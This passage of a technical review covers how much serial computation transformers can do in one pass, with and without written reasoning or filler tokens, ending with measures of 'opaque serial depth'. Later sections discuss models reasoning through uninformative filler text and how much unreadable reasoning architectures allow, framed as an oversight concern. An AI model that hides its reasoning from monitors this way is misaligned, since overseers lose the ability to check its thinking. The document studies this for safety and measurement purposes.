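2. Layer 2 scores the ordinary moves. It also records, for both ends of every edge, which nodes are at most one edge away.
3. Each layer from 3 to k − 1 doubles the distance that these records cover, much like path merging.
4. Layer k checks which of the current node's unvisited neighbours have the target in their records.

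| Layers (k) | Doubling layers | Look-ahead horizon in edges | Bits for the largest possible count, 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | about 64 |
| 8 | 5 | 33 | about 650 |
| 12 | 9 | 513 | about 10,700 |

The last column shows a less obvious limitation of the construction. The records store counts of possible routes instead of a yes or no, and these counts can roughly square in every doubling layer. The column's figures come from the upper bound in Ma and Sojoudi's proof. Models usually store numbers with 16 bits, so the construction would work on real hardware only for small k. Resetting every positive count to 1 after each layer would avoid the growth, but the construction doesn't do this.

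A model can search in its text for targets beyond the horizon and use search inside each pass to shorten that text. Suppose one neighbour of the current node leads into a region of 500 nodes with no exit, and another leads to the target 20 edges away. If the ordinary method enters the closed region first, it writes 1,000 nodes before it returns, one for each step in and each step back. An eight-layer network avoids this detour because the target is within its horizon of 33 edges and can't be reached from the closed region. If the target were 100 edges away, the network would search blindly in its text until it came within 33 edges.

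### What the look-ahead theorem doesn't guarantee

The network tests only whether the target is within its horizon, so it may not take the shortest path. In Ma and Sojoudi's example, edges lead from u to v, from u to the target, and from v to the target. With a horizon of 2, both v and the target pass the test. If v has the lower number, the network goes to v and reaches the target in two moves instead of one.

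The test also measures distances through nodes that the search has already visited, so the network can move into a dead end. Suppose edges lead from u to v, from v back to u, and from u to the target. With a horizon of 3, v passes the test because the target is two edges away through u. If the network moves to v, it has no unvisited neighbour to move to, so it goes back to u and then to the target, taking three moves to reach a node that was one edge away.

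Ma and Sojoudi calculated the worst-case efficiency of a stronger policy, which always picks the neighbour with the shortest remaining path through unvisited nodes. Efficiency here is the length of the shortest path divided by the number of moves. If the search can reach n nodes from the start, the worst case for a horizon of L is (L + 1)/(2n − L − 3), as long as n is at least L + 2. For 1,000 nodes, this is 0.15% with a horizon of 2, 1.7% with a horizon of 33 and 35% with a horizon of 513. Ma and Sojoudi don't claim that their transformer carries out this policy.

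Even for the stronger policy, those percentages overstate the benefit of a longer horizon. The largest possible number of moves is 2n − L − 3, which falls from 1,995 at a horizon of 2 to 1,964 at 33 and 1,484 at 513. Efficiency rises mostly because the shortest path in the worst case gets longer. If the target is just beyond the horizon, the network may still explore nearly everything else first. The theorem doesn't cover typical graphs, where the benefit could be much larger.

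The construction also needs attention without a causal mask, so an ordinary language model couldn't run it unchanged. The proof about training covers only the two-layer network, so it doesn't show that a deeper network would learn to look ahead.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess provides a test outside artificial tasks. Leela Chess Zero is an open chess program that combines a tree search with a neural network, whose policy part suggests promising moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies this policy network without the tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares and no causal mask. It picks a move in a single pass and reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

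Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They removed those that a smaller, weaker network could solve, and those that Leela couldn't, which left 22,500. They then looked for traces of the third move, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. They found three kinds of evidence:

- They replaced the activations of one square with those from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move ends reduced the probability of the correct first move substantially, for example from 50% to 13%. Most other squares mattered much less.
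- One attention head in layer 12 carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this one attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% down to 18%.
- A simple probe predicted where the third move ends with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe on an untrained network reached 15%.

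*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to the fifth and seventh moves. The signal weakens with distance, and the seventh move seems close to the limit. Cruz also studied 609 positions in which the network gave two good first moves roughly equal probability. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the other line's first move more likely, which suggests that the network compares several lines of play.

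The network can't be searching the full tree. If each side has 30 legal moves, three moves lead to 27,000 positions and seven to about 22 billion, while the network has only 64 tokens. It must narrow the search to a few lines very early, probably by recognising promising moves. The seven moves therefore measure how far some selected lines extend, and we can't compare them directly with hops along a chain or with Ma and Sojoudi's horizon.

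Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that are hard to solve with simple rules, and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also don't have a precise account of the algorithm it uses. Cruz says that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Planned-for words in language models

Language models sometimes prepare a later word before they write the next one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looks for this in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of its prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". A model has to find the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an".

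Reading a future word from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model planned it. For example, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future tokens, even though the task doesn't require a plan. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a word causes it to write that word later and to write a suitable context first.

The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always chose "a". To find the cause, Hanna and Ameisen broke the activations down into *features*, components that each respond to one concept. They found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching these features off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger helped models that had failed.

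Models can sometimes work out a later word but fail to use it when choosing the words before it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left", models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could find the answer 1, but still wrote "there are 1 dog" instead of "there is 1 dog".

Longer plans were much rarer. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets. The larger models found a rhyme more than half the time, but didn't build the second line around the rhyming word. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that kind of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a feature for "rabbit" shaped the line that ended in that word.

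The choice between "a" and "an" takes two dependent steps, so these experiments show planning over a very short distance. They also don't isolate the effect of depth, because larger models have longer vectors as well as more layers. A model can write a line of verse from a plan that never appears in the text, but it may only need to choose one word, without searching through alternatives.

### Heuristics instead of search

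A network can give the same answers as a search without running one. It can instead use a *heuristic*, a rule based on features of the input that usually go together with the right answer. In chess, for example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once usually wins one of them. A search would discover this by working through the knight's move, the opponent's reply and the capture. Jenner and colleagues point out that a network might just recognise the geometric pattern.

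Reachability has similar shortcuts. Suppose a graph has 100 nodes, of which 90 form one connected cluster and ten have no edges. The rule "two nodes are connected if both have at least one edge" is right for every pair, and it only requires counting. In a graph made of two separate cycles of 50 nodes, the same rule labels every pair connected, which is right for only 49.5% of pairs. Constant-depth circuits can therefore reach 100% accuracy on the first kind of graph, even though no constant depth is enough for every graph if TC0 ≠ LOGSPACE.

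The method a network learns depends on its training data, as the title of *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025) indicates. The paper cites a study in which leading language models were almost perfect at connectivity on small graphs. That accuracy doesn't show how many steps the models performed, since simple features may be enough to get the answers on small graphs.

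Leela's training directly encourages heuristics. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how developers train the policy network to predict how often a tree search visits each move. The search may examine many positions one after another, but the network has to match the search's result in one pass. If certain types of position usually have the same best move, the network can learn that association instead of using its layers to search.

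Sandmann and colleagues also calculated which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. Counting layers from 0, the Elo rating of this play rose from 993 after layer 5 to only 1,082 after layer 10, then to 1,356 after layer 12 and 2,268 after the last layer. The sharp increase starts around the layer where Jenner and colleagues found the head that carries information back from the third move. This fits with look-ahead contributing much of the network's strength, but other computations in those layers could also explain the increase.

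Heuristics can also hide a search that succeeded. In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but chose a different move at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*, and they found the usual signs of look-ahead in them. Many solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the last layers shifted towards safer moves. When they altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. The tree search used in training would have put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training target didn't cause the mistake.

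Accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of whether a model searched. The model may answer correctly using a rule that skips the steps, or answer wrongly even though its look-ahead found the solution. One better test is to vary the number of steps a problem needs while removing other clues, as Saparov and colleagues did with their balanced graphs. Another is to change the activations that would carry an intermediate result and check whether the answer changes. Jenner and colleagues combined both ideas by choosing puzzles that a weaker network failed to solve and altering boards in ways that changed Leela's answer but barely affected the weaker network's.

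## What do written steps and filler tokens add?

A model may still complete a search that needs more dependent steps than one forward pass allows if it writes tokens along the way. A model that writes 100 tokens and then answers runs 101 passes in a row, and each pass can read the tokens from earlier passes. With 28 layers per pass, the computation can go through up to 2,828 layers in sequence.

However, a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits of information to the next pass. Written reasoning therefore suits computations in which each step produces a small result, such as a node's number or the product so far. For larger results, the model has to write several tokens.

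### One token per gate

Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything a circuit of T gates (AND, OR and NOT) can, however deep the circuit. Each token is the output of one gate, and the gates are ordered so that each comes after its inputs. The vector that encodes each position also stores the type of the next gate and which values it takes as inputs, so the whole circuit is built into the network.

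Their example has two inputs, a NOT gate on the first input, and an AND gate that combines the second input with the output of the NOT gate. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1:

1. The plan at position 2 specifies a NOT gate on value 1. Attention retrieves value 1, which is 0, and the MLP computes NOT 0. The network writes 1, which becomes value 3.
2. The plan at position 3 specifies an AND gate on values 2 and 3. Attention retrieves both, which are 1, and the network writes 1. This is value 4, the answer.

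A written token feeds a computed value back into the first layer, where the network can use it like any other input. A transformer can therefore evaluate a circuit one gate per pass, which takes only a few layers. The vectors only have to be long enough to hold gate numbers, with a constant number of bits per entry. Any polynomial-time program translates into circuits of polynomial size, so polynomially many written tokens are enough for every problem in P.

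The plan is specific to one prompt length, however, so the construction uses a different network for each length.

### One token per machine step

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, constructed a single network that simulates a *Turing machine*, the standard theoretical model of a computer, on prompts of every length. The machine has a fixed set of internal states and a tape divided into cells. At each step, it reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there, changes its state and moves the head one cell left or right.

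The transformer writes one token per machine step, which records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. To produce the next token, it works roughly as follows:

1. It reads the current state from the last token.
2. It finds the head's position by averaging all earlier moves, with +1 for right and −1 for left.
3. It looks for the latest earlier step at which the head was on the same cell, and retrieves the symbol written then. If there was no such step, the cell still holds its original content.
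4. It looks up the machine's rule for this state and symbol, and writes the result as the next token.

Step 3 is harder than it looks because attention returns an average instead of a sum. If the head is at position 3 after 11 moves and again after 21, the averages are 3/11 and 3/21, so the two visits to the cell don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with *layer normalisation*, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. The network computes 1/11 and 1/21 as well, then normalises the vectors (3/11, 1/11, −3/11, −1/11) and (3/21, 1/21, −3/21, −1/21). Both become (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20, and their dot product is 1. For position 2, the normalised vector is (2, 1, −2, −1)/√10, and its dot product with the position 3 vector is 0.99, so attention can pick out the exact match.

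A transformer can thus carry out t machine steps with t written tokens. Conversely, an ordinary program can run each forward pass in polynomial time, so it can also run polynomially many passes in polynomial time. Transformers with polynomially many written steps therefore solve exactly the problems in P. The construction relies on some non-standard details, such as a causal mask that stops a position from attending to itself.

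*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* gives a similar simulation with weights limited to −1, 0 and 1, but the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the running time. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with logarithmic precision can simulate every Turing machine if the number of written tokens is unlimited.

### How many tokens does it take?

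What a transformer can compute with written steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the prompt length n. The table covers transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision.

| Written tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | still only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to n | every regular language, and so also the A5 word problem |
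| proportional to n² | also directed connectivity |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of tokens doesn't help because a circuit can try every possible chain. Suppose a model writes ten tokens, each either 0 or 1. A circuit can check all 1,024 possible chains at once. For each chain, it tests whether the model would have written each token given the ones before it. Only the real chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. The extra work is parallel, so the depth stays constant. Li and colleagues proved this for fixed-point numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal give a weaker limit, LOGSPACE, for floating-point numbers, but they know of no problem for which logarithmically many steps help.

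Lower bounds on the length of a chain are mostly open. He and colleagues conjecture that the A5 word problem needs at least on the order of n/log n tokens. They also trained four-layer networks to write every running product, or only every second, fourth, eighth and so on. The networks that wrote every product got every answer right, and all the others did no better than guessing. Depth can't explain the failures, since four-layer networks with feedback at every position can track about 30 elements in one pass, and writing every second product requires only two multiplications per token. The networks evidently failed to learn the longer steps.

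### Separating depth from extra training signal

Written steps also give a network more feedback in training, so better results don't prove that the added depth helped. Li and colleagues controlled for this by training networks in three ways. One group learned from the final answer alone. Another learned to write the partial results as a chain. A third predicted the same partial results at the prompt's positions without writing anything, so it received equally detailed feedback but had only one pass.

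Shallow networks of the third kind did well on addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, up to a reasonable length. They mostly got about 20% on products of permutations of five objects, no better than guessing among five numbers, while the networks that wrote their steps did well. Written steps also greatly improved shallow networks on two other tasks that probably can't be done in parallel, circuit evaluation and repeated squaring modulo a prime. With written steps, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. This suggests that the gain comes mostly from serial computation, at least on these tasks.

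### What a dot can compute

A *filler token*, also called a pause token, is a token whose content is fixed in advance, such as a dot. It can't carry a result from one pass to the next, since the dot is the same whatever the model computed. But the model still calculates a vector at each dot's position, so dots provide extra space for parallel computation.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) demonstrated this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* on a task called 3SUM. The input is a list of numbers, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and carries are dropped. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the digits of the last three add up to 10 in both positions, which becomes 0 without the carry.

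With six dots after the input, a network can assign one dot to each pair and process all the dots in parallel. One layer adds up the pair at each dot, so the dot for 73 and 27 holds 90. The next layer checks the input for a third number that brings each dot's sum to zero, which for this dot is 10. The answer position then checks whether any dot has a match.

Four-layer networks with 34 million parameters learned to solve 3SUM perfectly with filler tokens. Without filler tokens, accuracy was low even after five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the list grew to 12 numbers.

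In another task, the network had to count pairs of numbers that add up to zero. A random shift disguised the numbers, and only the last input token identified the shift. The causal mask prevents earlier positions from attending to that token, so the network can't decode the numbers at their own positions. Filler tokens come after the input and can attend to all of it, and a network with them reached 94% accuracy.

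To learn to use the filler dots, the networks needed training examples that wrote out the sum of every pair, which can be done in parallel. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, didn't teach them to use the dots.

### Padding gives width, precisely

Filler tokens can't take a transformer beyond TC0, because they make the circuit that simulates it larger but not deeper. London and Kanade (2025) show in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens and short vectors can compute exactly the functions in AC0 if their precision is constant, and exactly those in TC0 if it is logarithmic.

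The construction assigns one filler token to each gate of a circuit and one to each wire. Two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit. In the first, each wire token copies the value at its source. In the second, each gate token adds up the values of its incoming wires, and the MLP compares the sum with a threshold. A circuit with 10,000 wires therefore needs more than 10,000 filler tokens.

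At constant precision, padding has been proven to help if the network can differ for each prompt length. Circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate every unpadded transformer of this kind, but AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. At logarithmic precision, a similar proof would require stronger lower bounds for threshold circuits than are known.

London and Kanade also proved that filler tokens can't replace layers. At constant precision, for any fixed number of layers, a transformer with some larger fixed number of layers can solve a problem that the shallower one can't solve with any polynomial number of filler tokens.

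*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) showed that few other design choices change what padded transformers can compute. At fixed depth, they are equivalent to AC0 at constant precision and to TC0 once precision grows at least logarithmically. This holds for ordinary softmax attention and for an idealised version that averages only the highest-scoring positions. It also holds for vectors of almost any length, provided each position has enough bits to store its own address. The table compares the two ways of adding tokens.

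| Added tokens, polynomially many | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | exactly AC0 | exactly TC0 |
| Written by the model and read back | every problem in P | every problem in P |

If TC0 ≠ NC1, filler therefore doesn't help with long A5 products or connectivity in large graphs.

### Do trained models benefit from filler?

London and Kanade trained two-layer networks to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. With a causal mask and no filler, accuracy fell to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits. Without the mask, accuracy was nearly perfect up to 200 bits. Networks with the mask and one filler token per bit did even better.

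All of them needed extra feedback in training, and none did better than guessing when trained on the final answer alone. The filler networks learned to predict at the j-th dot whether the string contains at least j ones, and a second layer can calculate the parity from these predictions. The masked networks without filler learned the parity of the string so far, because earlier positions can't count the ones in the whole string. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the filler tokens from the effect of the different training signal.

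Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which two older language models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well with and without filler on common benchmarks. Recent open models gain a little. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy at adding two facts from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-hop task about the positions of letters, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%.

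The filler helped when placed between the question and the answer, but not before the question. This fits with the causal mask, because dots before the question can't attend to it. The improvement on two-hop questions is also consistent with the theorems. Two hops are well within these models' depth, so extra positions may just make it more likely that the model finds the right facts in early enough layers.

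Pfau and colleagues worry that a model could reason while producing tokens that reveal nothing about the computation. Any easy text, such as a repetition of the question, would serve as filler. London and Kanade think the risk is limited because filler helps only with parallel problems and most reasoning in training data is sequential.

### One long chain or many short ones

Another way to use more computation is to have a model answer many times and take a vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares this with writing a single longer chain of thought. In its task, a graph consists of two separate, identical parts, and the model has to decide which of two target nodes is in the same part as the starting node.

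A chain of polynomial length is provably enough, because the model can write out an ordinary graph search. But a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss, assuming that TC0 doesn't contain LOGSPACE. The short chains can run in parallel, and a majority vote only requires counting, so the whole procedure is still a constant-depth circuit.

For longer chains, they used a simplified model of reasoning in which each step looks up the neighbours of one node. If the graph is two separate paths of 20 edges with randomly numbered nodes, 19 look-ups are enough to find the answer. With at most nine look-ups, accuracy is exactly 50%, because the search can't have linked the start to either target. Taking a vote among such short chains doesn't raise accuracy.

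Short chains can also be inefficient even when they are long enough to reach the target. Suppose two routes connect each junction on a path to the next, one twice as long as the other, and nothing at the junction indicates which is shorter. With 20 junctions, a chain that has room only for the shortest path must take the shorter route at every junction, and the probability of that is at most about one in a million.

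Their theorem shows that in a larger case, with 100 junctions and short routes of five edges, a chain of 1,200 look-ups succeeds at least 86% of the time, while one of 600 succeeds at most 55% of the time. Both chains are long enough to cover the shortest path, which has 500 edges. In general, the number of short chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

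The assumption of one look-up per step is heuristic, since a transformer might cover several edges per token, but tests on actual models showed the same pattern. For both a small transformer trained on the task and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model, there was a range of lengths in which slightly shorter chains needed many more attempts to reach the same accuracy. The drawback of long chains is that the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

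### What happens if you erase the chain?

He and colleagues asked what a trained model can do if someone replaces its reasoning before it answers. They proved three theorems, all based on the ceiling of a task, which is the best accuracy of any constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit:

- *Necessity.* If the replacement doesn't depend on the original chain, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The model may have run thousands of passes to write the chain, but none of that work reaches the answer.
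- *Depth.* No procedure with a fixed number of passes can write the model's chains, even approximately, if the model's accuracy is above the ceiling. For a model that is 90% accurate on A5, the imitation has to differ from the real chains by at least 0.88, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.
- *Locality.* The answer takes just one more pass after the chain ends, so a shallow circuit must be able to read it from the question and the finished chain. All the serial work is in the chain.

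The theorems hold for every transformer, however it was trained. They also apply to models that produce a whole text at once and then refine it, if the number of refinements doesn't grow with the input.

The results on A5 match the predicted number. Small networks trained to write the running product were 100% accurate on sequences of up to 128 elements. When He and colleagues replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). For networks also trained with reinforcement learning on the final answer, accuracy fell from 71–80% to the same level.

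They then tested open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on two years of the AIME, an American school competition. The models were Qwen3-32B and three distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. After each model wrote its reasoning, He and colleagues overwrote it, closed the reasoning section and made the model complete a "Final Answer" line immediately.

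Replacing the chain of thought with filler reduced accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60, where 1 means that every answer is right. Accuracy with filler was between 0.13 and 0.33, and the largest model scored highest. On the AIME, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.69 on one year's problems and by 0.82 on the other's.

### Shuffled sentences and shuffled tokens

Shuffling the sentences of the chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 0.045. Shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 0.000 on the AIME and 0.333 on MATH-500, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains.

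The sentence result doesn't imply that the order of reasoning is unimportant. The model had already reasoned in order, and a sentence somewhere in the chain states the conclusion, so the model only has to find that sentence to answer. Results from truncated chains support this. When He and colleagues kept only the first 25%, 50% and 75% of Qwen3-32B's chains on one AIME set, the model answered 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems correctly, and the kept text already contained the answer for 16%, 38% and 68%.

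They attribute the failure on shuffled tokens to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. A simpler explanation is that shuffling destroys most of the evidence about which of the many numbers was the conclusion, and a deeper network couldn't restore it. They also prove that two models can write identical chains and react to shuffling in opposite ways, so a drop after shuffling is weak evidence about the chain itself.

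### A depth limit or a missing skill?

We can't infer from the benchmark losses what share of problems are too deep for one forward pass. Nobody knows the ceiling of MATH-500 or the AIME, and the same experiment gives large losses on tasks whose ceiling is 100%. The table shows Qwen3-32B's results on tasks described in ordinary language.

| Task | Number of items | Ceiling for long inputs | Accuracy with full chain | Accuracy with filler |
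|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 product | 4 | 1/60 | 62% | 1% |
| Product in the cyclic group of 60 elements | 4 | 100% | 60% | 1% |
| Odd or even number of coin flips | 16 | 100% | 91% | 48% |
| Counting marked items | 16 | 100% | 97% | 17% |

Counting is easy for a constant-depth circuit, yet erasing the chain lowered the model's accuracy on the counting task by 80 percentage points. Even the A5 result can't reflect a depth limit at this length, because four elements can be multiplied pairwise in only two rounds. He et al. report that they had wrongly expected almost no loss on the cyclic group and the counting task, and the largest losses on A5 and the coin flips. They note that their theorems give an upper bound on accuracy after erasing, but no lower bound.

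The small networks show the difference even more clearly. A four-layer network trained to write its steps dropped to chance accuracy without them, even on sequences of eight elements. Four-layer networks trained to give the running product directly can track about 30 elements, but the first network had never learned to answer without written steps. It also dropped to chance on the cyclic group, so its match with the chance rate of 1/60 on A5 isn't evidence for the ceiling.

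The reasoning models may be in a similar position. Their training rewarded long chains of reasoning, but the test makes them answer immediately after a long stretch of meaningless text. The strangeness of the text is probably not the main cause, since accuracies with an empty reasoning section and with the three kinds of replacement text were all within 0.11 of each other. But all four versions require an immediate answer, which the models have had little training in giving.

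A fairer test would train copies of the same models to answer the benchmark problems directly and then compare them with the originals. Good results would show that the models were deep enough, but poor results would be ambiguous, because training on final answers can fail even when depth isn't the obstacle, as it did for the small networks.

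## How deep is the unwritten computation of a real model, and must hard reasoning be written out?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity of experiments on written reasoning by calculating depth from a model's architecture, without giving the model any task.

### Counting steps instead of layers

The number of layers is a poor unit of depth because no rule determines what counts as a layer. Rescaling a vector could be a layer of its own or part of the layer around it, and an attention layer does much more in sequence than a single multiplication by a matrix. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore break the whole model down into a circuit of elementary operations and define its depth as

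Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of Length(P))

Here f is the function the model computes, and C can be any circuit that computes f with a number of gates polynomial in the number of parameters. This size limit excludes lookup tables. The limit hardly matters for today's transformers, whose ordinary circuits are already shallower than a lookup table, but it could matter for a much deeper future model.

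*Opaque serial depth* is the greatest serial depth between one point that people can read and the next. In an ordinary language model those points are the tokens, so the count restarts at each written token. The opaque serial depth of a 10,000-token answer is therefore the depth of one forward pass over the full text.

The counting rules are simple:

- Combining two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one, is one step.
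- Applying a function to a single number is one step. An example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
- Operations that can run at the same time count only once.
- Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the rules on a small MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products (two steps) and applies ReLU (one step), for a total of four. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products, which takes three steps, so the whole network takes nine. With eight neurons per hidden layer, the sums in the second hidden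 layer and the output would each take one more step, for a total of 11, although the network would do more than twice as much arithmetic.

### The bounds for Gemma 3

The same method gives bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models. The smallest has one billion parameters, 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers. In 22 of its layers, each position attends only to a window of 512 tokens. Such a layer takes 169 steps:

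| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| Four normalisations of the vector, 17 steps each | 68 |
| Attention | 71 |
| MLP | 28 |
| Adding the two results to the existing vector | 2 |

The other four layers attend to the whole prompt, which can have 32,768 tokens. Attention sums over these tokens twice, and each sum takes 15 steps instead of nine, so each of these layers takes 181 steps. Reading in the token and producing the scores for the next one take another 48 steps. The total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490 steps.

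| Model | Layers | Bound at maximum prompt length | Steps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | about 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | about 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | about 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | about 188 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Prompt length affects the bound even less. Doubling the prompt adds 8 steps for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

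### Thousands of steps and a handful of hops

A depth of 4,490 steps can be consistent with models learning to chain only three to five look-ups, because most of the steps are parts of long sums. In a 169-step layer of Gemma 3 1B, 124 steps belong to sums over the entries of a vector or over the tokens in the window. Each sum combines many numbers into one, and the network needs several sums to work out a single attention score. A position reads from other positions only once per layer, so the 4,490 steps contain at most 26 reads in a row.

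The 26 reads don't determine the number of hops either. With pointer doubling, a model can follow the longest chain that fits in its prompt in 17 layers, while a model that has learned to follow one pointer per layer needs a layer for each hop. The depth bound is the same in both cases because it depends on the architecture, not the weights.

### What an upper bound can show

A circuit of depth 4,490 can compute everything that Gemma 3 1B computes in one pass. If a task needed a deeper circuit, the model couldn't do it without writing out intermediate steps. But nobody has proved that any practical task needs one, and even the claim that a fixed number of layers can't solve the A5 word problem depends on a conjecture.

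A bound also doesn't show that the model uses that many steps, or that no shallower circuit exists, and it can be much higher than necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that calculates bounds from a model's code in a few seconds. Its result for Gemma 3 1B is 5,728, 28% higher than the bound calculated by hand. One reason is that the program counts adding a constant after a sum as a separate step, although the constant could be included in the sum.

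This uncertainty also affects comparisons between models. The program gives 4,096 for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that the mixture-of-experts design probably lowers depth. But their example has only 28 layers, compared with 48 in Gemma 3 12B. At Gemma's number of steps per layer, 28 layers would give about 6,600, so the number of layers accounts for most of the difference.

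### Redwood Research's version

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published its own version of the measure in 2026 because it wants AI companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. It calls this version *NLS depth*, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Each gate may compute any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. The small MLP has depth 1 because a single gate can turn one number into another.

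For Gemma 3 1B, the result is 1,954 instead of 4,490. Three savings account for most of the difference:

- The model stores numbers with 16 bits, so a 32-bit value can hold two of them, and the first level of a sum can combine four numbers at once.
- One gate can do several simple operations together, such as multiplying two numbers by their weights, adding them and applying ReLU.
- Most of the normalisation can run alongside other operations.

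With these savings, a layer with a 512-token window takes 73 steps instead of 169. Redwood Research approximates the total number of steps in a standard transformer as L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17), where L is the number of layers, D the vector length and T the prompt length. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count.

Both calculations use the same model, so an absolute depth figure means little without its counting rules. Redwood Research suggests that companies with secret architectures should report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way.

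The two measures also differ in what they treat as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and whether training mainly pushed the text to resemble human writing. Redwood Research accepts any token whose meaning comes from initial training on human-readable material, as long as developers don't later turn it into a code for something else. Its standard can therefore classify a model before training starts, but it counts text as readable even if training has garbled it.

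Suppose Gemma 3 1B wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning that nobody could understand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition would no longer count those tokens as readable points, and its bound could rise to about 4.5 million. Redwood Research's figure would stay at 1,954.

Among open models that write out their reasoning, Redwood Research found none with an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that continues and training compute grows fivefold per year, depth will grow about 22% per year, doubling every three to four years.

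DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an exception that shows a flaw in the measure. It repeats a simple normalisation procedure so often that the procedure adds 12,200 steps over 61 layers. Each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so Redwood Research doesn't think the procedure enables any hidden reasoning.

### How the architecture changes the bound

The bounds above stay low because information can return to the first layer only as a token. Other designs let it return, or pass to the next token, in a form that people can't read. The table shows how Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds grow, without constant factors. The row for looped transformers follows from Redwood Research's rule that k repetitions multiply the depth by k.

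| Design | What continues without text | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | nothing beyond one pass | L (log T + log D) |
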